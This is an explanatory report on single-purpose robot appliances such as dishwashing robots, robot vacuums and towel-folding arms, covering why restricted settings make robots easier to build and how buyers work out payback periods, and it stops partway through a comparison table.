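# Single-purpose robot appliances: their economics, their markets and their record before general-purpose robots

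## What is a single-purpose robot appliance?

A single-purpose robot appliance is a robot that a company sells as a finished product to do one job, with little or no engineering at the customer's site. Robot vacuum cleaners are the familiar example. A larger, newer one is the dishwashing robot that the San Francisco company Armstrong Robotics installs in restaurants. *Armstrong Robotics wants to create general purpose kitchen robots, starting with dishwashing* (Wessling, 2025) describes three ready-made robot arms, each with seven joints, that load a restaurant's dish machine. They reach into tubs of dirty cups that may be full of spilled coffee, and they peel greasy plates off a stack. Thirty sensors and a neural network that Armstrong trained on millions of examples of dishes locate each item to within millimetres. The arms switch between about a dozen kinds of fingers, including one with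 a thumb that slips between stacked plates and a magnetic one that lifts cutlery in bunches.

By November 2025 the robot was running 24 hours a day in several restaurants. When it runs out of dishes or something goes wrong, a screen shows staff how to fix the problem. To wash some dishes by hand, staff press a button and the arms move up out of the way.

The robot is an appliance because of how a restaurant gets it. Armstrong brings in the hardware one day and aligns the software the next, while the restaurant stays open. Someone inspects the robot once a month, and the restaurant has a number to call when it breaks, as with the companies that already rent dish machines to restaurants. In a press release, Armstrong promises one monthly subscription for installation, operation and maintenance, so the restaurant never has to hire a robot engineer.

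Some engineers and founders argue that single-purpose robot appliances can pay for themselves years before robots that do many jobs, so a new company should build them first. This argument is easy to state imprecisely, partly because "single-purpose" can mean more than one thing.

### Narrow in task, in hardware or in setting

A robot has a narrow task when it does one job. It has narrow hardware when its body is good for little else. It has a narrow setting, or constrained setting, when the objects, layout, lighting and presence of people around it vary little, or when someone has arranged them to suit the robot. The three often go together, but they don't have to.

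Two dishwashing robots show the difference between general hardware with a narrow task and hardware that is itself specialized. Armstrong uses general-purpose arms. Only the fingers are specific to dishes, and the company replaces these cheap parts every month or two. Dishcraft Robotics, an earlier Silicon Valley startup, built a scrubber whose hardware was specialized throughout. Axios' *A robotic dish-scrubber for commercial kitchens* (2019) describes restaurant workers sorting about 70 plates and bowls into a cart and wheeling it into the machine, where a magnetic arm picked up the items one at a time. The restaurant needed special dishes with magnets in them, and the machine could not clean cups. These restrictions made the robot's job simpler. Armstrong's robot handles unmodified dishes, and the company spent two and a half years on perception alone.

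Other robots are built for one task but work in many different places. Dusty Robotics' FieldPrinter drives over the bare concrete of a building site and prints the floor plan on it, so that crews can see where walls and pipes go. Every site is new to it. The Infinite Loop's *What robot makers learn from the people using their machines* (2026), an article from an outlet run by the computing company Nebius, describes how Dusty's staff rehearsed by scattering building debris over their office floor and still met surprises. At one San Francisco site, Wi-Fi networks in a neighbouring 30-storey residential building slowed the robot's connection until it was unusable. A robot vacuum cleaner also does one job, in homes with different floor plans.

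A robot with a general-purpose body can be used for a single task too. CATL, a Chinese battery maker, uses humanoids (robots with a roughly human body plan) to push connectors into battery packs in a factory, according to Epoch AI, a research group that has surveyed what autonomous robots can do. A humanoid's body is about as general as any on sale.

The definition of "one job" is somewhat flexible. Miso Robotics makes Flippy, a robot arm that works a restaurant's fry station. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet your new robot fry cooks*, reports that the latest version fries and portions more than 40 menu items. Chef Robotics sells arms that scoop food into trays on a production line, and even rice behaves differently when its temperature changes slightly. Frying is one job for the buyer, who would otherwise pay a person to do it, though engineers may have to treat it as forty.

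Settings can be constrained to different degrees, and people have to do the work of constraining them. In Ohio State University's *Why household robot servants are so hard to build*, the roboticist Ayonga Hereid points out that the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner picks up cables and small furniture before it starts. Ajay Agrawal, who teaches entrepreneurship at the University of Toronto, expects much larger changes in restaurants. He told Rogelberg that the restaurants that gain most will redesign themselves around what the robot can do and give people the remaining work. A restaurant that rebuilds its kitchen for a robot has a more constrained setting than one that installs an arm beside the fryer, but it also has to pay for the rebuilding.

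### Factory arms, dishwashers and general-purpose robots

An ordinary factory arm is narrow in use, like an appliance, but differs in who does the engineering. Epoch AI gives the example of an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. The arm itself could do many things. The International Organization for Standardization's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines an industrial robot as a "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" with three or more programmable axes. The arm becomes a welding robot only after specialists program it for that joint on that line and add fixtures, safety equipment and tests. The cost of this work is called the integration cost. In *Robots and Jobs*, a study of industrial robots and employment in the United States, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) estimate that the services of local integrators, who install, program and maintain the equipment,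 make up about two-thirds of the cost of robots.

An appliance maker does most of that engineering once, in the product, and spreads the cost over every unit it sells. For example, Dusty's first FieldPrinter carried its printer in the middle of the machine, so it could not mark the floor close to a wall. A drywall contractor noticed this during a trial, and Dusty moved the printers to the edges and added a front section that extends. Dusty made these changes to the product itself, whereas an integrator would have solved the problem for one site. The distinction is still a matter of degree, since Armstrong's two days in the kitchen are also a kind of integration.

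The household dishwasher is also hard to classify. It does one repetitive chore, arrives finished and plugs in, and several common definitions make it a robot. A popular formula defines a robot as anything that senses, thinks and acts. Mikell Taylor of Veo Robotics, a company that worked on safety sensing for factory robots, rejects this formula in *What is a Robot?* because vending machines and dishwashers would qualify. Tapomayukh Bhattacharjee, a roboticist at Cornell, says in ASME's *What the Home of the Future is Missing Today* that a "smart" dishwasher could count, because it senses, decides and then acts physically. IEEE Spectrum's *Dishcraft Robotics Takes Over Dishwashing From Humans* says in passing that readers may already have a dishwashing robot at home. In *The word “robot” has been hijacked*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes an Oxford dictionary definition that is also broad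 enough to include dishwashers, under which a robot is a machine that can carry out a complex series of actions automatically.

Stricter definitions exclude the dishwasher. Taylor prefers to require that a robot sense or act on something outside itself, but a dishwasher senses and acts only inside its own tub. ISO's definition requires a programmed mechanism with some autonomy that performs "locomotion, manipulation or positioning". On a plain reading, spraying water at plates that a person has put in place is none of these. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the International Federation of Robotics' definition, which excludes machines with a single purpose, such as looms and elevators.

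Taylor's test for what counts as a robot is the most useful one for thinking about appliances. A dishwasher works because its maker has built a constrained setting into the box and left the awkward part, loading the dirty plates, to a person. By this test the dishwasher is an ordinary machine, and Armstrong's machine, which does the loading, is a robot.

The International Federation of Robotics' definition of an industrial robot would suit this subject badly. Taken literally, it would include Armstrong's general arms and might exclude Dishcraft's purpose-built scrubber, although both wash dishes for restaurants. The economist Adachi notes that its requirement of several axes also excludes the Roomba, iRobot's robot vacuum cleaner, although ISO's separate category of "service robot" covers cleaning in the home. Statistics on industrial robots are therefore of little use for studying robot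 appliances. Participants at a roundtable reported by Robohub remarked that a robot loses the name once it does its job well and becomes a vacuum cleaner or a car. Counting only the things people still call robots would therefore miss some of the successes.

A general-purpose robot is meant to do many different jobs on the same hardware. It need not look human. Unlike an appliance, it comes with the maker's promise that it will take on jobs beyond the one it did on the first day. A company can sell an appliance while aiming to build a general-purpose robot. Gary Kagan, Armstrong's chief operating officer, describes the company's vision as "general-purpose robots starting with dishwashing", and says that customers already ask about frying, wrapping cutlery and cleaning the bathroom. Armstrong's current robot only washes dishes, so it counts as an appliance until it does another job.

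### Terms for measuring a robot's work

The success rate is the share of attempts that end in an acceptable result, and it means little unless the reader knows what counts as an attempt. If a robot handles 99% of dishes correctly and failures are independent, it will complete a 25-dish rack without a failure about 78% of the time (0.99 to the 25th power). Its maker could honestly report a success rate of 99% per dish or 78% per rack.

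An intervention is an occasion on which a person, on site or remote, has to help the robot. Not every failure requires one, since a robot may drop a plate and pick it up again unaided, and a robot that has run out of dishes may need a person although it has not failed. Who helps also matters, because it affects the manufacturer's labor costs. In Armstrong's early installations, the company paid an employee, whom it called an "ambassador", to stand by and fix problems. In a later one, the restaurant's own staff took over this work.

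Remote operation, or teleoperation, means that a person somewhere else controls the robot's movements in real time. A draft of the next edition of the standard, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), defines teleoperation in nearly those words and also describes a semi-autonomous mode, in which the robot's own program and a person's inputs jointly determine the motion. The draft still classes a teleoperated manipulator as a "robotic device" and not as a robot, so the classification is not quite settled. For a buyer or investor, the amount of remote control matters. Stepping in for one difficult grasp is an intervention, but if a remote worker steers all day, the success rate measures that worker's skill, and the customer still depends on human labour, now done somewhere else.

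The throughput ratio is the robot's output per hour divided by a human worker's output per hour at the same job. Utilisation is the share of available hours in which the robot does useful work. Together they give a day's output:

daily output = worker's hourly output × throughput ratio × available hours × utilisation

Suppose a worker loads 400 dishes an hour and a robot loads 200, for a throughput ratio of 0.5. The robot is available 24 hours a day. If dirty dishes keep it busy 60% of the time, it loads 400 × 0.5 × 24 × 0.6 = 2,880 dishes a day, fewer than the 3,200 a worker would load in an eight-hour shift without pauses. At 80% utilisation, it loads 3,840, more than the worker. A slower robot can therefore load more dishes in a day than a worker, but only where there is enough work to keep it busy, which is less likely in a restaurant that closes at ten than in one that never closes.

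Transfer is a robot's ability to do a job with objects or in places that were not in its training. A robot that folds towels in one laundry may need none, but a robot used in an unfamiliar home needs a lot, because the towels, the table and the light will all be different.

A robot foundation model is a control model that developers first train on broad data from many tasks or robots and then usually tune to a particular task. According to Epoch AI, some developers start from models that already connect images and language, some derive actions from video-generating models, and others train on huge simulations or large collections of recorded robot movements. The older approach is to train a separate model from scratch for each task. A product that uses a foundation model can still be single-purpose, because a company can tune the model to one chore, put it in an arm and sell the arm as an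 appliance.

### The strategy as separate claims

Two roboticists give the case for starting narrow in its plain form. Steve Cousins, chief technology officer of Relay Robotics, which makes delivery robots for hotels, told ASME that a general design brings in so much complexity at the outset that nobody can get any value from it. He would start with the simplest useful thing and add to it. Hereid likewise sees special-purpose machines as the answer to the complexity of household work, and general-purpose home robots as a long way off; he wrote that around 2022. Taken apart, the strategy makes three claims, and many of its supporters add a fourth:

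1. Narrow robots can pay now.
2. General-purpose robots cannot pay yet.
3. Therefore a company should start narrow.
4. The narrow product then grows, into more customers, more tasks or a general-purpose robot.

A robot appliance pays for its buyer if it has a short payback period, which is the time needed to recover the purchase price from net savings. It pays for its maker if it sells for more than it costs to build, install and support. A robot can save a restaurant money every month even if its maker loses money on every unit.

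The advice to start narrow also does not follow from the two claims before it. Even if narrow robots are profitable and general ones are not, a founder might do better to work on the general robot if it will arrive soon enough to make the narrow one obsolete before the company has earned back its development costs. If neither kind is profitable yet, it may be sensible to wait. The choice of first market, meaning the one task and type of customer a company starts with, also matters, and companies that start narrow disagree about it. Axel Hansen, Armstrong's chief executive, favours starting with one task but told Wessling that very few restaurants flip enough burgers or fry enough potatoes to justify this kind of robot. Miso has built its business on the fry station.

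Growth is a separate question from profit. A narrow robot might earn good money in a few hundred kitchens and spread no further, because there are few possible buyers or because its penetration, the share of possible buyers who own one, stays low. It would be a sound small business but would disappoint investors who expected a large one. Conversely, a product that loses money might bring in the data and customers that make a better robot possible, if someone is willing to cover the losses in the meantime.

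Any of these claims can be true while another is false, so each needs its own test. Costs and field performance help show whether narrow robots pay. The history of earlier machines, including failures, helps show whether starting narrow is good advice and how far such products grow. Whether general-purpose robots will take over the same jobs depends largely on how soon they become reliable and cheap.

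## Why is a robot easier to build when its setting is restricted?

The claim that single-purpose robots can already be profitable depends on the claim that a robot needs much less ability when people restrict where it works and what it encounters there. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be* (2019), calls such restriction "enveloping". In industrial robotics, the envelope is the space in which a robot can work successfully. Floridi extends the word to any surroundings that people have arranged to fit a machine's simple abilities.

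The broadest evidence comes from a March 2026 review by Epoch AI, which covered factory work, housework and navigation. Its main finding was that autonomous robots do well in surroundings that are either controlled or forgiving, and badly elsewhere. A robot meets fewer surprises in a controlled environment, and its mistakes do little harm in a forgiving one. Because the review compares demonstrations and deployments that differ in many ways at once, it cannot show how much each kind of restriction contributes. Experiments that change one condition at a time are better suited to measuring this.

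### Familiar objects in familiar places

A robot's maker has to collect data and run tests for each new kind of object, because each has its own shape, weight and ways of going wrong. Physical Intelligence, which develops robot foundation models, reports that its robot folds t-shirts and shorts successfully 95% of the time, but harder items such as jeans only 75% of the time. A laundry that sends the robot only easy items gets the higher success rate without any improvement in the robot. The maker can allow more variety in the objects if the place and the task are tightly restricted. Epoch AI found that warehouse robots reliably pick thousands of types of object, because the surroundings are stable and the robots only have to pick things up and put them down.

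A robot is also easier to build when the object it works on is always in the same position. Robots fit windscreens to new cars on assembly lines, where each car body arrives at the same spot in the same condition, but technicians replace broken windscreens by hand because every damaged car is a little different and the old glass has to come out first.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how heavily recent control models depend on regular conditions. It evaluated ten models that steer a simulated robot arm using camera images and a written instruction, changing one condition at a time. Physical Intelligence's π0 succeeded in 94% of attempts under the original conditions, 80% with different lighting, 70% with a different layout of objects, 16% with the camera in a different position, and 7% when the arm started from a different pose. Several models, including π0, coped well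 with extra objects on the table but failed far more often when the object they had to pick up was in a new place. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had memorized positions.

Lighting mattered less than one might expect, at least for models that receive images from a camera on the robot's wrist, where the close-up view changes little when the room gets darker. Three models that relied on a distant camera alone lost between 50 and 72 percentage points when the lighting changed. A maker can therefore sometimes add a cheap wrist camera instead of controlling the light. Lighting also had little effect on the model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which lost 1.6 points under changed lighting and 21.3 points when the testers rearranged the objects.

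The newest models handle variation better, though unevenly. *M-WAM* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares four models that all succeed about 98% of the time on the standard version of the same benchmark. On the varied version, their average success rates are 23%, 51%, 83% and 85%. Even the best of them, the paper's own model, succeeds only 60% of the time when the arm starts from an unfamiliar pose. A buyer who saw only the standard scores could not tell these models apart, but the differences might not matter in a setting that never varied.

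### Training data that match the conditions of use

Most of these changes would hardly trouble a person. Moving the camera, for example, doesn't make a can of soup harder to pick up. The models fail because the benchmark deliberately trains them only on the standard conditions and then tests them on different ones.

A company whose robot works in a restricted setting can train it in conditions close to those it will work in. It can bolt the camera to the same frame in every unit, start the arm from the same pose and record training examples on the customers' own dishes or towels. Narrow data alone may still not be the best choice. Epoch AI cites a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute, over 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials, in which a model pretrained on broad data and then tuned matched or beat single-task models on nearly all tasks. The advantage of a restricted setting comes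 in the last stage, when the developers tune the model to the conditions it will meet.

A robot with one job can also get by even if it ignores its instructions, a defect that would make a general-purpose robot useless. When Fei and colleagues rewrote some instructions to name a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, the models they tested tended to carry on with the original object, so success fell nearly to zero. A towel folder can still do its job with this defect because it only ever has one instruction.

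### How errors multiply, and what retrying does

Most useful jobs consist of several steps, and one failed step can spoil the whole job. If a job has *n* independent steps and each succeeds with probability *p*, the whole job succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. A ten-step job succeeds about 90% of the time at 99% per step, and about 99% of the time at 99.9% per step. Cutting each step's failure rate by a factor of ten therefore cuts the job's failure rate by roughly ten. At 90% per step, which might look respectable in a demonstration, the job succeeds only about 35% of the time.

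This calculation assumes that the robot gets one attempt at each step. Suppose instead that it detects a failed step with probability *d* and then tries once more, with the same chance of success as before. Each step now succeeds with probability

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *p*

The table shows the chance of completing all ten steps.

| Success per attempt | No retry | Detects half of failures, retries once | Detects 90% of failures, retries once | Detects every failure, retries once |
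|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 57% | 83% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 95% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 99.999% |

A robot that succeeds on 90% of attempts, detects every failure and retries once does as well over ten steps as a robot that succeeds on 99% of attempts and never retries. Further retries help less when detection is imperfect, because the robot does not retry failures it misses. A robot that succeeds on 99% of attempts and detects 90% of its failures completes the ten-step job about 99% of the time, even with unlimited retries.

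Restricting the setting can improve every quantity in this calculation. Familiar objects and positions raise *p*. If a person delivers the dishes already sorted, the robot has fewer steps to complete. Detection is also easier when the camera always views the same empty tray, because anything that should not be there stands out.

The calculation also holds only if a failed attempt leaves things as they were. Joe Jones, the co-inventor of the Roomba, ran into this problem with Tertill, a later garden-weeding robot. In IEEE Spectrum's *Roomba Inventor Joe Jones on His New Weed-Killing Robot*, he explains that an early version could usually work its way out of tight corners, but that each failed movement could dig its wheels further into the soil and make the next attempt harder. Cooking is worse, because a robot that detects overcooked pasta can't fix it by trying again. Retries also do little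 when the first failure has a lasting cause, such as a smeared lens.

### Why navigation tolerates errors that grasping does not

Epoch AI found navigation to be the most mature ability it examined, and explains that a robot can be 10 cm off when crossing a room but not when grasping a glass. For example, if a gripper opens 10 cm wide and the glass is 7 cm across, one finger comes down on the rim when the gripper is more than 1.5 cm off centre.

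Navigation tolerates larger errors than grasping does, and its errors are also easier to correct. A robot that drifts while crossing a room can measure its position again and steer back, and the room is unchanged. A robot finger that strikes a glass may knock it over, possibly spilling water, and the robot then has a different and harder problem. Grasping also involves contact forces, which navigation mostly avoids. This is partly why navigation systems trained in simulation carry over to the real world more reliably than grasping systems.

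Manipulation tasks differ in how much error they tolerate. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested real robots with cameras in positions that were absent from training. Its new method succeeded in all 30 attempts at a task with a laptop lid, which is large and whose movement is constrained by the hinge, but in only 14 of 30 when the robot had to align headphones precisely with a stand. An older training method succeeded at the headphone task in 5 of 30 attempts.

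Navigation failures can be dangerous. Wheeled delivery robots occasionally get stuck in the middle of a road, and robot vacuum cleaners can fall down stairs. iRobot gave its Roomba vacuum several cheap safeguards against falls. According to *iRobot Roomba* (2002), if a sensor misses the edge and a wheel goes over, the robot detects the change in that wheel's motor current and reverses. If that fails too, ten anti-skid plates on its underside grip the floor. The designers also built it to survive several three-foot drops onto concrete.

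Adding steps to a job makes it more likely to fail, but adding independent safeguards like these makes failure less likely, because a fall gets past them only if every one misses it. If three safeguards each miss one fall in ten, together they miss one in a thousand.

### Keeping people out of reach

A robot's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed. An arm with an effective moving mass of 10 kg carries 20 joules at 2 metres per second and about 0.3 joules at a quarter of a metre per second. If the arm works near people, its maker therefore has to slow it down, limit its force, or add sensing that stops it in time. If nobody can get within reach, the arm can run fast and grip hard, and the maker has to prove much less about its safety.

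Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that picks items in warehouses, works close to human speed in a zone that people do not enter. Epoch AI lists the zone among Vulcan's main limitations, but it also spares Amazon the difficult problem of making the arm safe around people. General-purpose robots that walk among people have no such zone. In September 2025, Rodney Brooks advised people not to come within 3 metres of a full-size walking robot, Scientific American reports. He was concerned about falls and poor coordination, and part of his *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* covers the problems that engineers must still solve before people can safely be near walking humanoids.

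A home robot cannot be kept away from the family, so its maker usually makes it safe by keeping it small, slow and weak. The designer then has to find a way to do the job with very little power.

### How the first Roomba did a person's job differently

Jones and his colleague Paul Sandin proposed the robot at iRobot in 1999. In *Don't Fear the Robot* (2020), Jones describes how nearly every part of the design came from abandoning the way a person cleans.

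An ordinary vacuum cleaner draws about 1,400 watts, which would have emptied a Roomba-sized battery in about a minute. A larger battery would have made the robot too tall to fit under furniture, and too expensive. The designers turned to the carpet sweeper, a nineteenth-century device whose rotating brush lifts dirt with very little power. A sweeper cleans more slowly and less deeply than a vacuum, but a robot can spend longer cleaning. If it runs every day, surface dirt has no time to work into the carpet.

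A few months before the launch, iRobot showed a prototype to a focus group. The members liked it until they learned that it had no vacuum, and then they halved the price they would pay. The project manager insisted on adding a vacuum, but the designers could spare only 3 watts for it. Jones found that a very narrow inlet could match the air speed of a normal vacuum while moving very little air, so the vacuum did some cleaning even though it was added for marketing reasons. The focus group's reaction is at odds with Jones's maxim that "the result matters, the method doesn't", because the members valued the robot less once they knew its method, although it cleaned as well as before.

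The robot also had to avoid getting stuck. It was round, with its two drive wheels on the diameter, so it could always turn on the spot until it faced a way out. At its simplest, the control program needed two behaviours, Cruise and Escape. Cruise always sent the motors a command to drive forward. Escape sent a command only when the bumper hit something, turning the robot away from the side that was hit. Escape had the higher priority, so whenever it sent a command, a piece of code called an arbiter passed that command to the motors instead of Cruise's.

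A person vacuums in rows and remembers which parts are done. To do the same, the first Roomba would have needed to know its position, and around 2000 the sensing for that would have added over $1,000 to its cost. The robot sold for $199, iRobot's Helen Greiner told MIT Technology Review in *Will Home Robots Ever Clean Up?*, and the company left out even a remote control and a charging station to keep that price. So the Roomba drove until it hit something, turned, and drove on, covering the floor more or less at random.

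A simple model shows why random motion was good enough. If a robot's passes fall at random and it sweeps a total area *k* times that of the floor, it misses a fraction of about *e*⁻ᵏ. Sweeping an area equal to the floor misses 37% of it, and sweeping three times that area misses 5%. A person would find this frustratingly inefficient, but the robot's time has little value. If the next day's path is independent, only about 0.25% of the floor is missed on both runs. A missed patch does little harm, and the robot can try again the next day without anyone having to detect it.

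A home is a restricted setting only in comparison with a street, and the model's two rules were not enough for a product. In IEEE Spectrum's interview, Jones says that a robot that only bounces has trouble covering a cluttered space, so the Roomba spends part of its time following walls and obstacles. It also has to handle two hazards at once, such as a wall it meets while backing away from a stair. The earliest version had perhaps six behaviours, and handling the special cases brought the total to more than 50. Imitations that stopped at about six got stuck frequently.

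The same reasoning applies to Tertill, a garden-weeding robot. A gardener pulls weeds out by the roots to avoid coming back soon. Tertill stays in the garden, so it can cut the tops off every day until the roots die, and it doesn't need a mechanism for pulling roots. It also doesn't need a camera to tell weeds from crops, because it avoids anything over 5 cm tall.

In all these cases the machine gets roughly the same result as a person by a method that would suit a person badly. A designer who starts from the human method tends to assume the machine needs perception and dexterity. Floridi distinguishes a task's difficulty, the skill it demands, from its complexity, the number of steps and amount of computation it takes. Machines are poor at difficult tasks and good at complex ones, so the designer should turn difficult tasks into complex ones, and usually does so by changing the surroundings.

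### The dishwasher, where the setting comes in the box

The dishwasher is an extreme example of this approach. As Floridi observes, its maker put a waterproof box around a simple mechanism instead of building a humanoid to stand at the sink. The box solves most of the problems described above. Racks hold the plates at known angles, and the machine sprays water everywhere, so it doesn't need lighting or vision to find each plate. The door keeps hands out, so the water can be hotter and the detergent harsher than a person could work with. If a plate comes out dirty, it can go through again. A cycle may take two hours, far longer than washing by hand, but the owner seldom minds.

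A person still has to load the dishwasher, because picking up a greasy plate of unknown shape and fitting it between others takes perception and grasping. Floridi describes a trade-off in which more capable machines need less enveloping, meaning less adaptation of their surroundings. Armstrong's robot takes over the loading, but it needs far more sensing and training than a dishwasher does.

### Someone has to supply the order

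People keep a setting restricted by sorting, loading, clearing and tidying. Dishcraft's scrubber needed workers to sort plates into a cart. According to IEEE Spectrum, Tertill needs a border at least 5 cm high around the garden, and works better if the owner removes big rocks and fills in holes.

*More work for Roomba?* (Coggins, 2022) reviews research on how robot vacuums change housework. Owners clear cables and clothes off the floor before each run and rescue the robot when it gets wedged under a chair. They also clean what it misses, including the corners, which it cannot reach because of the round shape that helps it escape tight spots. Owners clean their floors by hand less often than before, but many spend as much time on floors in total. Coggins notes that stoves and washing machines also changed housework and raised expectations without clearly reducing the hours spent on it.

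The evidence on time comes largely from a 2007 study, when robot vacuums had no maps and few sensors, so it probably overstates the burden of a current model. It may also count some work that people would have done anyway, since a person clears the floor before vacuuming by hand too, and many households want a tidy floor for its own sake. The accounting principle holds regardless:

labour saved = labour the job took before − labour spent preparing, loading, rescuing and finishing

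Suppose a household used to vacuum for 60 minutes a week. With a robot, the household still spends 60 minutes a week if clearing the floor takes 5 minutes a day, rescuing the robot and emptying its bin take 10 minutes a week, and vacuuming the corners takes another 15. If clearing the floor takes only 2 minutes a day, the robot saves 21 minutes a week.

Households rarely keep track of the extra work a robot creates, and many owners in the 2007 study grew fond of the robot and did not mind that work. A business, however, pays wages for it. If a dish robot replaces eight hours of washing a day but the staff spend two hours sorting dishes for it and clearing its faults, the restaurant saves six hours. A seller who quotes eight has overstated the saving by a third.

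## When does a single-purpose robot earn back its cost?

A business that knows how many hours of labour a robot saves can work out whether it is worth buying by putting a price on those hours and subtracting what the robot costs to own and run. The same calculation works for a dishwashing robot and a humanoid, so the business can also use it to compare them.

### The buyer's formula

The value of a robot's work in a year is:

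yearly value = labour cost per hour × available hours × throughput ratio × utilisation

The labour cost per hour is everything an employer pays for an hour of work, which can be far more than the wage. The roboticist Benjie Holson estimates in *Humanoid Robots*, an essay from around 2024, that an office cleaner in Silicon Valley costs more than $70 an hour, including taxes, health care, supervisors and the contractor's profit. He takes $30 as a more typical American figure. Staff turnover adds the cost of hiring and training new workers. Knuhtsen, Patel and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Robotics Levels of Autonomy*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Amazon's warehouses lose 2–4% of their workers every week and that this makes their labour 56% more expensive.

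An employer benefits from the time a robot saves only by paying for fewer hours or putting that time to good use. If a robot saves a cook 20 minutes a shift, the restaurant gains nothing until the manager shortens the shift or gives the cook other useful work.

The buyer then subtracts the costs:

yearly surplus = yearly value − (price ÷ lifetime) − service − supervision − interventions

The price includes installation. Supervision is the cost of the people who watch the robots and assign their work. The cost of an intervention is the value of the helper's time and of the output lost while the robot is stopped.

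Lost output can be the larger part of what a robot's failures cost. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that when early warehouse picking robots failed, about 40% of failures needed a person, who took around six minutes to get the robot working again. At 550 picks an hour and a 99% success rate, a robot fails 5.5 times an hour, and about two of those failures need a person. The robot is therefore stopped for about 13 minutes for every hour it spends picking. At a 99.9% success rate, it is stopped for just over one minute.

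The payback period leaves out the yearly hardware cost, because that is the money the buyer is trying to recover:

payback period = price ÷ (yearly value − service − supervision − interventions)

If we ignore interest, the yearly surplus is positive exactly when the payback period is shorter than the robot's lifetime. A cautious buyer wants the payback period to be much shorter, in case the robot breaks early or the work runs out.

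### Holson's estimate for a humanoid

Holson applied this reasoning to a humanoid and set out his assumptions so that readers could change them. He directs robotics at Robust.AI, which makes a non-humanoid robot, so he had a commercial interest in the answer. He also spent eight years working on general-purpose robots at Google X.

He assumed a price of $60,000, which he called a very low guess, and a life of three years, so the hardware costs $20,000 a year. Two repairs a year cost $4,000, including a week of lost work each time. One remote operator, paid $50,000, looks after 50 robots, which adds $1,000 per robot, and a little on-site management adds another $1,000. The total is $26,000 a year.

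A person working six eight-hour shifts a week at $30 an hour costs about $75,000 a year. If the robot replaced that person completely, it would leave a surplus of $49,000 a year. Holson cut the $75,000 by 15%, because a person who runs out of work switches to something else, while a robot without the right training stands idle. He then divided the result by three, because he expected robots to work at a third of human speed. That left about $21,000 of value, so the humanoid lost about $5,000 a year. It would take nearly four years to pay back its cost, longer than it would last.

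The threefold penalty was a forecast for two or three years ahead. When Holson worked at Everyday Robots, a sprint to speed up the robot's table-wiping cut the time to about 45 seconds, while a person did a better job in 4.5 seconds.

Small changes to some of these inputs turn the loss into a gain:

- **Speed.** The humanoid breaks even at about 2.5 times slower than a person. At twice as slow, it earns nearly $6,000 a year.
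- **Hours.** A second shift doubles the value to $42,500. If service and supervision double too, the robot costs $32,000 a year and earns about $10,500. But Holson warns that a robot that works longer hours spends more of them charging and probably wears out sooner. If it lasted only a year and a half, it would lose money again.
- **Price.** It breaks even at a price of about $46,000.

Without the 15% penalty, a robot with enough skills to stay busy all day would produce $25,000 of value, still less than it costs. So on Holson's figures a faster robot is worth much more than a more versatile one, which favors building a robot that does one thing quickly. But he assumed that the customer had a full shift of work for the robot. A single-purpose robot may lose far more than 15% of its time if the customer has little work of that kind.

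### The same sum with newer prices

Robots without legs are cheaper than legged ones. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), a paper on a low-cost open-source arm, lists commercial arms at $7,000 to over $40,000 and lighter six-joint arms at $1,500 to $3,000. *Nori A3* (2026) reports that a wheeled robot called Stretch sells for about $25,000 and that the paper's own two-armed wheeled robot sells for $1,688.

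Holson's other assumptions look optimistic. *CostNav* (2025), a benchmark that measures navigation robots by their economic cost, uses a two-year robot lifetime taken from a company's accounts, though the machines may last longer. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that robots doing simple manual jobs start with one remote supervisor each. They expect this to improve to perhaps ten robots per supervisor, far fewer than Holson's 50.

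Suppose a robot costs $25,000, lasts two years and shares a remote operator with nine others, while Holson's other assumptions stay the same. The hardware then costs $12,500 a year instead of $20,000, but remote supervision costs $5,000 instead of $1,000. The total annual cost is $22,500, so the robot still loses about $1,250 a year. If every robot had its own operator, the operator alone would cost more than twice the value of what the robot produces.

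The $1,688 robot would do much better if it could do the same work. But its strongest joints are rated at 95 kg·cm, so an arm stretched out half a metre can hold less than 2 kg, including part of its own weight.

As hardware gets cheaper, labor becomes the main cost, and how much labor a robot needs depends on its reliability. *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology* (Fang, Tao and Li, 2026) considers a production line with 50 robot stations. If each station succeeds 99% of the time, at least one fails in about 40% of cycles, and the factory needs someone there almost continuously. At 99.99%, at least one fails in 0.5% of cycles, and a remote worker can deal with it. The paper is theoretical, and its thresholds are illustrative.

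### A robot arm with one job

*Models Matter* (2026), a paper on teaching robots tasks that depend on contact forces, puts the cost of a simple installation at about $40,000 for the arm, gripper, controller and accessories, plus $20,000 for setup. One arm running for 24 hours does about 75% of what a person does in an eight-hour shift, so its hourly output is about a quarter of a person's. Two arms do between 150% and 200% of a person's shift.

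Suppose an industrial laundry buys one such arm to fold towels and runs it around the clock, six days a week. If the arm replaces six hours of labour a day at $30 an hour, it saves $56,160 a year. (The next section covers how fast real towel-folding robots work.) Assume that service costs $4,000 a year and that remote operators, working in three shifts and each looking after 20 robots, cost $7,500 per robot. Laundry staff also spend half an hour a day loading towels and clearing faults, which costs $4,680. That leaves $39,980 a year, enough to pay back the arm's $60,000 price in 18 months.

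A smaller laundry might have only two worker-hours of folding a day, which would take the arm eight hours. That work is worth $18,720 a year. The cost of remote supervision falls to $2,500, but the other running costs stay the same, so the payback period rises to eight years. A lightly used arm may last longer than three years, but few buyers would count on it lasting eight.

A faster arm would not help the smaller laundry, because it would finish the towels sooner and then stand idle. No robot can save more than the two hours a day that people there now spend folding. A buyer should therefore start with the labour the task takes today, which limits what any robot for that task is worth.

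The table compares these cases, in dollars per year.

| Case | Value of work | Hardware | Other costs | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, Holson's figures | 21,250 | 20,000 | 6,000 | −4,750 |
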